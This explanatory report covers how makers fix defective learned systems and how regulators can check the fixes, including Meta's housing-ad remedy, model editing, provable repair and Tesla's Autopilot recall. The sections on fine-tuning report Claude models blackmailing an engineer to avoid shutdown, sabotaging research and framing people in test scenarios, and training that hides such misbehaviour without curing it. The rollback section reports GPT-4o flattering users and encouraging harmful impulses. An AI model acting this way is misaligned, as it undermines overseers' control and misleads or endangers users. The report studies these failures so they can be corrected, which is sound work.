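The settlement left the parties to negotiate the number. If they agreed on one, the court's oversight would last until 27 June 2026; otherwise, the agreement would expire at the end of 2022. After a short extension, the Justice Department (2023) sent the agreed targets to the judge on 9 January 2023, and the judge issued them as an order.

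#### How the system works

Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

score = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The estimated action rate is a learned model's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the model predicts more clicks from one group, that group sees the ad more often.

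The Variance Reduction System changes an ad's score by multiplying its bid. Suppose an ad has a bid of 2, an estimated action rate of 0.03 and a quality of 0.02. It scores 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08 and beats a rival on 0.07. If people like this user have already had more than their share of the ad, the system might multiply the bid by 0.8, which lowers the score to 0.068, and the rival wins. Another learned model determines whether the bid is adjusted up or down. Its inputs include a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience, but not the user's own sex or race. The remedy for one learned model therefore relies on another, and outsiders know little about how that second model works.

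#### How the settlement measures success

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. For each group, Meta works out an eligible ratio: of all the impressions of any ad that went to the eligible audience in the past 30 days, the share that went to members of that group. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions of the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

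variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, and those groups receive 12%, 17%, 60% and 11% of the ad's impressions. The differences are 8, 3, 10 and 1 points, which add up to 22. The variance is half of that, 11%, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience.

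Users state their own sex. Meta estimates race from surname and area of residence, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The pass mark is a level of coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is at or below 10%, or at or below 5%. The results below come from two reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that was the outside reviewer. The 2023 report covers January to April 2023, and the 2024 report covers May to August 2024.

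| Ads and variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions, sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
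| Over 1,000 impressions, race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| 300 impressions or more, sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 300 impressions or more, sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 300 impressions or more, race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 300 impressions or more, race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

From December 2023, at least 81% of the larger ads had to have a racial variance of 10% or less. The targets did not limit the variance of the other 19%.

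Meta beat every target in the first period, by 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points. It may have built a good system or negotiated easy targets. The letter to the judge gives no coverage figure from before the system existed, so we can't tell from it how much improvement the targets required.

#### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse the impressions for each housing ad, broken down by group. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage and compared the results with Meta's figures. In both reports the difference was 0.0 on every target.

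This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not the totals that went into it. Guidehouse had no records of individual users and, as Imana and colleagues point out, ran no test ads. It partly made up for this by creating test data, including ten million combinations of surname and area, and comparing Meta's results for that data with its own.

According to the 2023 report, 54.2% of ads in that exercise met the 5% limit without the privacy noise, but only 32.9% on average met it with the noise, on the same invented data. Over 30 runs, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The noise generally made the limit harder for Meta to meet, so it is not a reason to doubt that Meta passed. But it does mean that whether a particular ad met the limit depended partly on chance.

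Guidehouse also checked whether missing data could have changed its verdict. In 2024 it found that for about 1.7% of ads, Meta's count of impressions by sex differed from its count by race by more than 20%, mainly because one or the other was unknown. It recalculated the results with all these ads, and those with a similar mismatch in their eligible audience, counted as failures. For race at the 10% limit, the result closest to its target was then 83.0% against 80.1%, so the missing data could not have changed the verdict. Any regulator with incomplete incident records could run the same check.

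#### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and insurance, half to test for race and half for sex. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, aimed at lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Even so, the difference in racial variance is too consistent for the estimate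 to explain all of it, so the system did reduce the variance that the settlement measured.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it.

The same study contains good evidence that a binding numerical target matters. In October 2023 Meta extended the system to job and credit ads, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* by its vice president of civil rights (Austin, 2023), but no court order set targets for those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black, close to their estimate of the eligible ratio. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, not far from the 60–65% with no label. The test covered only one ad and three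 audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version did much less.

#### What the targets did not cover

The complaint listed seven protected characteristics: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The targets covered only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that they also did not cover combinations of characteristics. Suppose Black women, Black men, White women and White men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and an ad goes only to Black women and White men, in equal numbers. The variance is zero for both sex and race, even though Black men and White women, who are half the eligible audience, never see the ad.

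Counting impressions instead of people can also hide unequal reach. An ad that 100 men see once each, and one woman sees 100 times, has no variance by sex. The targets also did not require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions, so it could meet them by showing an ad less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else.

Coverage also gives a small ad the same weight as a huge one. Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in and calculated that if the 19% of ads allowed to miss the racial limit were the largest ones, they would carry 78.9% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exploited this, but the reviewer's reports were not designed to detect it. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for large and small campaigns, which would close the gap with little extra effort.

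#### The end of the term

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. It has no results for the five later four-month periods that ended before the term did. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, dated November 2025, contains no request to end the agreement early or extend it.

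*Remedies Abandoned*, a Human Rights Watch report (Walk, 2026), found that the office responsible, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, lost about 75% of its attorneys between January 2025 and spring 2026. A pass mark for software that keeps changing is of little use once measurement stops, and the court's order did not bind Meta to the targets after June 2026, although the Fair Housing Act still applied.

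### Unsafe situations that nobody has listed

Meta can count every impression because each one passes through its own computers, but the maker of a driverless car has no list of the situations its cars will meet. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as built and still fail to detect a red light against a low sun. The standard calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun that exposes it a triggering condition.

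The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. When a maker knows of a hazardous situation, it can change the design or restrict the car's use, and then test the result. The standard also has the maker search for unidentified hazardous situations by driving on public roads, simulating randomly varied scenes and studying incidents.

No search can prove that every hazardous situation has been found, so the maker decides in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much evidence would support a claim to have reached that level, for instance a number of hours of driving without a hazardous event. After release, it must keep watching for situations it missed. ISO 21448 leaves the numbers to the maker, which must justify them. A maker can follow the standard and still choose a lenient target, so a regulator would need to see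 the target and the reasons for it as well as the claim of compliance.

A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next encounter will bring a failure from a cause nobody has yet seen. The estimate is the number of causes that have produced exactly one failure, divided by the number of encounters. The five passings in the invented fleet had five different causes, so the estimate is 5 in 10,000, which is the entire failure rate. A maker that repaired only those five causes should expect its cars to go on passing buses about as often as before. If all five passings had shared a single cause, the estimate would have been zero, and repairing that cause might have removed most of the danger. Five incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation takes little work once the maker has disclosed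 the cause of each one.

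## Ways of changing a learned model, and what each lets an outsider check

A maker with a pass mark to meet must choose how to change the system, and some changes leave a regulator much better evidence than others. The table assumes that the regulator can get the maker's files, which the law does not always allow.

| Remedy | What changes | Record it leaves | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
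| Return to an earlier version | The whole model, back to weights already used in public | The old file and its history in use | That the restored file is the old one |
| Retraining with added examples | Every weight, starting afresh | Training data, settings, new weights | That the new examples are in the data |
| Fine-tuning | Potentially every weight, usually slightly | A smaller set of examples, weights before and after | What the maker trained on, and how closely it resembles the test |
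| Direct editing | A few chosen weights | The exact difference between old and new | Which weights changed and, for some methods, a mathematical guarantee |
| A rule, instruction or filter | Only the code or text around the model | Code or text that a person can read | What the rule requires, and how the system behaves with and without it |
| Deletion | The data, or the whole model, goes | Logs and a statement from the maker | Very little directly |

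Whatever the remedy, an outsider can compare hashes to check that a car or server is running the release the maker tested. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. A hash identifies the software but gives no information about how it behaves.

Makers' records often lack evidence about behaviour too. For *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues collected faults from machine-learning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The projects' own tests could verify the fix for only 13.3% of them. These were faults in ordinary program code, which is easier to test than trained weights.

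### Going back to an earlier version

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a user feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

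OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreement. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Similarly, the two parts that Waymo blamed for its school bus failures may not have looked faulty individually.

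By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night, as a stopgap, it changed the written instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could do this without first working out which change was to blame, because restoring the earlier weights removed everything the update had done, including any faults that nobody had yet noticed. A return to an earlier version therefore comes closest to replacing a mechanical part. The replacement already exists, a hash can confirm its identity, and it has a service record, which a newly trained model lacks. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

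An earlier version of a model can have the same fault, though, and it is unclear which version OpenAI restored. OpenAI wrote only that it had restored "the previous GPT-4o version". The DeepLearning.AI article identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. eWeek, a trade publication, traced the flattery to an update of 27 March 2025, a month before the one that OpenAI withdrew. If eWeek is right and OpenAI went back only to the March version, some of the flattery would have remained. If OpenAI went back to the November version, it probably removed both updates. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing the version number, but users had no way to check which version they were using.

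Outsiders also could not compare measurements from before and after the withdrawal. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its pre-release checks, and neither of its statements gives a rate for either period. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. After the withdrawal, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It sensibly replied that there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity, but one answer does not establish how often the model flatters users.

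Going back also loses whatever the update improved. In a car, it could undo other safety corrections, and the old weights may not work with newer maps or sensors. It doesn't help if the defect was there from the start. That may have been the case with Waymo, because the Austin school district's first video is from the day before the release that Waymo blamed.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

A maker that cannot go back usually trains the model further. In full retraining, it adds examples of the failure to the original data and starts again. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining is slow, that the maker may no longer have the original data, and that retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere and introduce new faults. An outsider can check that the new examples are in the data, but that doesn't show what the model learned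 from them. Repeating the training may not show this either, because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining from scratch because the maker continues training the existing weights on a much smaller set of examples. The model may get worse at tasks those examples don't cover.

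Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this on a network of 13,350 weights that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. The network broke one of its safety rules in some situations, so they fine-tuned it on examples to stop that. The fine-tuned network mishandled 650 (12%) of 5,466 test situations that the original had handled correctly. It also made 181 errors on the examples used for the repair, where the original had made three. The training had not settled when they stopped it after more than an hour, so better settings might have done less damage, but neither the maker nor a regulator can know in advance which settings will work.

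Even when fine-tuning succeeds on a test, the model's behaviour may not improve outside it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem in its Claude models. The test put a model in charge of tasks at a fictional company and gave it an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

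The researchers first generated about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, with responses in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then kept the same type of scenario but used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, which brought the rate down to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

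Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, and training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. A regulator who saw only the fall from 22% to 1% on the test would probably conclude that the defect had been fixed. The researchers warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

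Another training set consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, so the model itself had no opportunity to misbehave. This set was about 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like scenarios, but training on it matched that set's result on the original test and also improved the results of the wider audit.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and that model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Although Anthropic was studying its own products, it was reporting that its first remedy had not worked, which makes the finding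 more believable.

For a regulator, the most useful record of fine-tuning is therefore the set of training examples. If they closely resemble the test, a good score is weak evidence, and the regulator needs a held-out test made of cases that played no part in the repair. Similarly, if Waymo trained on what its cars recorded during its session with seven school buses in an Austin car park, a clean run past the same buses would prove little.

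### Editing the weights directly

Some researchers try to avoid the side effects of training by working out which weights hold a particular fact and changing only those. An outsider with both versions of the model can subtract one from the other to see which weights changed and by how much, much as a programmer can list changed lines of code. But people can't interpret these numbers, so checking the fix still requires tests.

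For several years, tests of model editing showed success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, suspected that the tests were too easy. They took 19,249 questions from three public collections and selected those that a language model got wrong. They then used six editing methods to insert the right answers and asked the questions again under realistic conditions. On the first model they tried, the methods' success rates ranged from 1.2% to 61.1%, with an average of 38.5%.

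New questions explained only a small part of the drop. When Yang and colleagues ran the customary tests on their own questions, the scores stayed close to 96%, and when they ran the realistic tests on two older sets of questions, the scores fell there too. The two kinds of test differed in four ways:

| Part of the test | Customary | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Worded exactly as in the edit, with nothing around it | Comes with instructions, as in ordinary use |
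| Producing the answer | The tester supplies the correct earlier words at each step | The model continues from its own words |
| Ending the answer | The tester cuts it to the length of the right answer | The model stops by itself |
| Marking | The share of the answer that matches | Another model judges the whole answer right or wrong |

One of their questions is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose an edited model starts its answer with "Pablo". The usual test marks that word wrong, replaces it with "Horacio" and has the model predict the next word. If the model then produces "Coppola", it gets half marks, although a real user would have received the wrong name.

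Cutting answers short hid even more failures. ROME, a well-known editing method, scored 95.4% on a sample of questions when the tester cut each answer to the right length, but 47.8% when the tester let the model generate until it stopped. Some models gave the correct answer and kept repeating it, which a user might forgive, but others then added something false.

Real products need many corrections, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. Average success across the methods fell to about 9%, with the best method reaching 40.5%, and later edits disrupted earlier ones. The edited models averaged only 21.3% on a test of whether their answers to unrelated questions had stayed the same.

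The study covered six methods on models with seven or eight billion weights, much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026. Newer methods may do better. Whatever the method, a regulator who receives a success rate should ask whether the test gave the model any help it wouldn't have in use. Editing is also a poor match for most safety defects. A marriage is a single fact with a right answer, whereas failing to stay behind a school bus may involve perception, prediction and planning at once.

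### Repairs that come with a proof

Provable repair, one branch of this research, offers a regulator a much stronger assurance than a test score. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and the acceptable outputs for it. A program then looks for the smallest change to the weights that guarantees an acceptable output for every input in the region, including those nobody has tried. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced the problem in this form.

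Their small example is a network with one input and one output. For every input from 0.5 to 1.5, the output should lie between −0.8 and −0.4, but it drops as low as −1. Lowering a single weight by 0.2 repairs it:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 (acceptable) | −0.4 (acceptable) |
| 1.0 | −1.0 (too low) | −0.8 (acceptable) |
| 1.5 | −1.0 (too low) | −0.7 (acceptable) |

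Three checks are enough because the graph of this network consists of straight lines, with a corner at 1.0. Along each line, every output lies between the outputs at its two ends. If the outputs at the ends and the corner are acceptable, so is every output between them.

The difficulty is that changing a weight in an ordinary network can also move the corners, and the engineer would then be checking the wrong points. Sotoudeh and Thakur got around this by keeping two copies of the network. One stays fixed and determines where the corners are, while the other supplies the values and receives the repair. If Δ is the list of changes to one layer of the second copy, the new output for input *x* is exactly

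*N*(*x*) + *J*(*x*)Δ

where *N*(*x*) is the old output and *J*(*x*) lists how strongly each weight in that layer affects it. In an ordinary network, a formula of this kind is only an approximation. Because it is exact here, standard software can find the smallest Δ that satisfies every check, or prove that no change to that layer will do. An outsider with the repaired network and the stated region can repeat the checks without trusting the maker at all.

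On the aircraft network, this method worked much better than fine-tuning. It took 21 seconds and caused no errors in the 5,466 situations that the network had previously handled correctly. But the network takes five inputs, and in 2021 the method could handle only two-dimensional regions on a network of that size, so the researchers repaired ten flat slices through the region where the safety rule applied, and the guarantee covered those slices. Of 5,466 other situations in which the original network broke the same rule, the repaired network still got 290 wrong.

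They also repaired a network that reads handwritten digits but got about 80% of foggy images wrong. For each of 100 images, they guaranteed the right answer at every point on the line from the clear version to the foggy one. Accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5% to as much as 65.5%, while accuracy on clear ones fell by 5.9 percentage points. The proof was sound for those 100 images, but the repaired network still misread at least a third of the other foggy ones.

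Later work extended the method to other kinds of region. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant credit. Their region consists of everyone who matches a given applicant except in protected traits such as sex or age, and the repaired model must give all of them the same decision. This mathematical region corresponds unusually well to something the law might call a defect. Across four standard datasets, fairness improved by an average of 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method. That improvement was measured, while the proof covers only the applicants chosen for the repair and people who differ from them only in protected traits.

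The region also misses a common form of discrimination, because within it an applicant's recorded race varies but their surname and address stay the same. A model that treats people differently by neighbourhood could satisfy the proof and still disadvantage a group whose members mostly live in certain places.

Repairs to language models are harder to guarantee. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that earlier guarantees applied only to small networks or to the last layer of larger ones, which has too few weights to accommodate many corrections. They instead repair the layer before it, in two models that classify text. Their method corrects every listed example, preserves the answers on a second list, and guarantees that small changes to the numbers inside the model will not undo any of the corrections. Because the search for a repair relies on an approximation, they check the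 finished network afterwards. A regulator could not readily translate the guarantee into a set of sentences that it covers.

Size still limits which networks can be verified. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes verification techniques as limited for state-of-the-art models, though advancing rapidly. The aircraft network takes five numbers as input, whereas a single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million.

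The other problem is specifying the region, and faster computers would not solve it. Nobody knows how to define a region in those 6.2 million dimensions that contains every picture of a school bus in low sun and nothing else. An engineer can specify a particular photograph with its brightness varied by up to 10%, and a proof about that would be real evidence, but it would not cover a bus seen from another angle. Provable repair therefore suits defects that someone can state in a few measured quantities, such as distance, speed or an applicant's age, and a regulator has good reason to ask for it in those cases.

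### Putting a rule around the model

A maker can also leave the weights unchanged and control what goes into the model or what comes out. It might block certain requests, check answers before anyone sees them, or have conventional code override the model's decision. Meta's Variance Reduction System, for example, adjusts an advertiser's bid without changing the model that predicts clicks.

An outsider can run the same system with and without such remedies, as researchers did with Meta's housing ads. When a maker retrains a model, an outsider can make that comparison only if the maker keeps the old version available.

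A rule in conventional code is also easy to read, but it often depends on a learned model to detect when it applies. Take the invented fleet that passes 20 stopped school buses in 10,000 encounters, and add a rule that the car must not move while a bus's stop arm is out. Suppose the model that detects stop arms misses 2% of them. If the misses are unrelated to the passings, the rule should leave 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 passings per 10,000 encounters. But if low sun causes both, the detector may fail in exactly the 20 encounters where the rule is needed, and all 20 passings remain. An inspector who read the code and tested the detector on ordinary scenes would miss this, so the detector needs testing on the scenes where the car failed.

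A rule that depended on recognising a bus's signals might not have stopped the Waymo car that had to query a remote worker about them.

A written instruction to a chatbot is weaker than a rule in code because the model may not follow it. OpenAI used such an instruction as a stopgap on the night of 27 April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that an instruction not to flatter might only hide the fault, because the weights still carry the effects of the training that rewarded flattery, and a long conversation or an unusual request may bring them out. The maker can also reword the instruction without issuing a new model, so a hash of the weights would not reveal the change. A regulator who accepts an instruction as part of a remedy should get a dated copy of its text and notice of every later edit.

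OpenAI seems to have regarded its instruction as temporary, since it began replacing the model the next day. Most instructions and filters are probably best used as temporary measures, because a maker can install them within hours while it prepares a better remedy.

### Deleting the data or the model

The most drastic remedy is to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered this several times. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their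 parents' consent.

Both cases concerned how a company got or kept its data, and the models may have worked well. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a product-defect case because the company's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the models built from them.

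Destroying a model stops it from doing harm, but an outsider can hardly confirm the destruction, because weights are files that a company can copy in minutes. The Everalbum order required a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. That gives the company a strong reason to tell the truth, but the regulator still relies on the company's word. Even after deletion, a replacement model may make the same mistakes if the company trains it on lawful data with the same gaps.

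Sometimes a company wants to delete only part of the data and keep the model. Deleting the records is not enough, because the weights still reflect them. The company can retrain from the beginning without those records, or it can use unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to approximate the same result with less computation.

*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) describes an audit for the technique that needs less computation. The auditor arranges for a second model to be trained from scratch on the remaining data, then compares the two models' accuracy on the deleted records. Suppose the company's model classifies 94% of the deleted records correctly and the retrained one 88%. The six-point gap suggests that the company's model still holds information about those records. If the auditor allows a gap of at most two points, the company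 fails the audit.

The comparison can mislead an auditor who relies on it alone. Some unlearning methods add random noise to the weights, and with enough noise both models do little better than guessing. The gap then disappears, and the company passes with a useless model. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis therefore also measure accuracy on separate test data.

The greater obstacle is cost, since the audit requires the full retraining that the company was trying to avoid. One proposal is to estimate the gap between the changed model and a retrained one from ordinary test results, and to retrain only when the estimate gets too large. That work used linear models, which are simple enough to retrain repeatedly. For a large language model, a single audit could mean repeating a training run that cost many millions of dollars, and the regulator would have to decide who pays.

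## Testing the remedy on cases its maker has not seen

When a maker reports that its repaired system handles every incident that led to the recall, the report is probably true and doesn't mean much. Good repairs almost always pass this check, but so do many bad ones, because the maker had those incidents in hand while it worked. Suppose a regulator thinks a remedy is equally likely to be sound or narrow, where a narrow remedy works only on scenes close to the recorded ones. A sound remedy passes the rerun 99% of the time and a narrow one 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the remedy is sound has risen from 50% to only 51%:

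(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

If the regulator instead uses a held-out test that a sound remedy passes 90% of the time and a narrow one 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the remedy is sound to 95%. A sound remedy is more likely to fail this test than to fail the rerun, but the test is far more informative because narrow remedies rarely pass it.

### Drawing up the cases

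To build such a test for school buses, a regulator could start by listing what varies from one stop to the next, using incident records, interviews with bus drivers and the maker's explanation of the defect. If the maker says a car drove on because it expected the bus to leave, the list should include buses that look ready to leave.

| What varies | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | Low sun, cloud, dusk |
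| Weather | 4 | Dry, rain, fog |
| Road layout | 5 | Two lanes, central turning lane |
| Position of the car | 4 | Behind the bus, oncoming, leaving a side street |
| Signals on the bus | 3 | All working, dirty lamps |
| What hides the bus | 4 | Nothing, a truck, a bend |
| Other traffic | 3 | None, stopping, overtaking the bus |
| Children | 3 | None in sight, at the kerb, crossing |

Even this short list gives 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 43,200 combinations. Staging them all at ten minutes each would take 7,200 hours.

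Software testers use a standard method to reduce the number of runs, choosing them so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, such as fog with a crossing child, or low sun with a turning lane. The table contains 418 such pairs, and each run covers 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough. The method can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together, and a learned model may well have such failures.

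Runs chosen this way are good for finding failures but can't show how often the car would fail in service. For that, the regulator has to draw cases at random and weight them by how common they are. Suppose it runs 400 cases, half of them in low sun because that is where it suspects trouble. The new version fails 24 of the 200 low-sun cases (12%) and 6 of the other 200 (3%). The raw failure rate is 7.5%. But if only 6% of real encounters happen in low sun, the estimate for ordinary service is

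0.06 × 12% + 0.94 × 3% ≈ 3.5%

How far such an estimate could be from the truth depends on the number of cases.

The regulator should keep the test cases secret, but the maker can fairly expect to know which conditions the test may include and what the pass mark is. After the maker submits the finished release, the regulator can record its hash and then draw random combinations of those conditions as the test cases. This order prevents the maker from tuning the release to the cases.

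Test cases are hard to keep secret on a test track. The car being tested has cameras and usually sends its recordings to the maker, so after one session the maker has a copy of every case, as Waymo did after its four hours with Austin's school buses. A regulator must either block the upload or treat those cases as ones the maker has seen.

### Running the old version as well

A high score for the new version is hard to interpret by itself, since the cases may have been easy. The regulator should therefore run the defective version on the same cases. Suppose the 400 cases come out like this:

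| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 310 | 5 |
| **Old version fails** | 60 | 25 |

The old version failed 85 times, so the test can detect the defect. If it had failed only twice, a perfect score for the new version would have been almost no evidence that the remedy worked. The remedy corrected 60 of the 85 failures and left 25. The five cases that only the new version fails are regressions, which need a separate search. Running both versions on the same cases also removes much of the noise, because the sun and the truck are the same in both runs. This pairing requires the maker to keep the old version in working order, which a regulator should demand as soon as it learns of a defect.

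The regulator can run the comparison on a track or in a simulator. A track test uses the real car with its real sensors, but staff can stage only a few dozen runs a day, with a dummy in place of the child. A simulator can run all 43,200 combinations overnight, but its images are artificial, and a camera that fails in real low sun may work in simulated low sun. The regulator should therefore run some cases in both. If the real car drives past the bus and the simulated one stops, the regulator shouldn't rely on the simulator for that condition.

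Recorded data has real images and is inexpensive to reuse, but it includes only what the original car's sensors captured. If the original car drove past the bus and the new version stays stopped, the rest of the recording shows the view from places where the new car would not be. Replay can therefore test whether the software detects the bus and what it first decides, but not whether the car stays stopped until the children have crossed. Replay also does not reproduce human decisions, such as the remote worker's wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a bus in January 2026.

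Self-driving cars are hard to test on recorded data because a car's actions change what it senses next. A program that reads medical scans doesn't alter the scan, so a regulator can test it entirely on recorded scans, preferably from hospitals that supplied no training data. Chatbots are easier still to test because the tester can use the product itself. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester should put each request to the old and new versions several times.

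### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA made a small comparison of this kind on Autopilot, Tesla's combination of cruise control and automatic steering. The defect was more in how the system supervised its driver than in how it perceived the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing document of the original investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside about half, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. They sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three types. Of these crashes, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it more than they should and did too little to keep them attentive.

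Tesla's recall of December 2023, number 23V838, had a remedy in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- An optional setting lets the driver switch Autopilot on with a single pull. With the setting on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. Otherwise the cruise control stays on, and the driver may not realise that the car has stopped steering.
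- Off the highway, the car checks the driver's attention more strictly as it approaches traffic controls.
- It also monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
- In the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

By the time NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. These crashes fell into the same three types as before, in almost the same proportions.

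| Type of crash | Original investigation | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

If the remedy had mainly reduced one type of crash, that type's share should have shrunk. But 20 crashes are too few to rule out a sizeable change in the shares, and a remedy that halved all three types would not have changed them. The crashes show that the hazard remained. Working out whether such crashes had become rarer requires knowing how far people had driven with Autopilot on, a figure that Tesla held.

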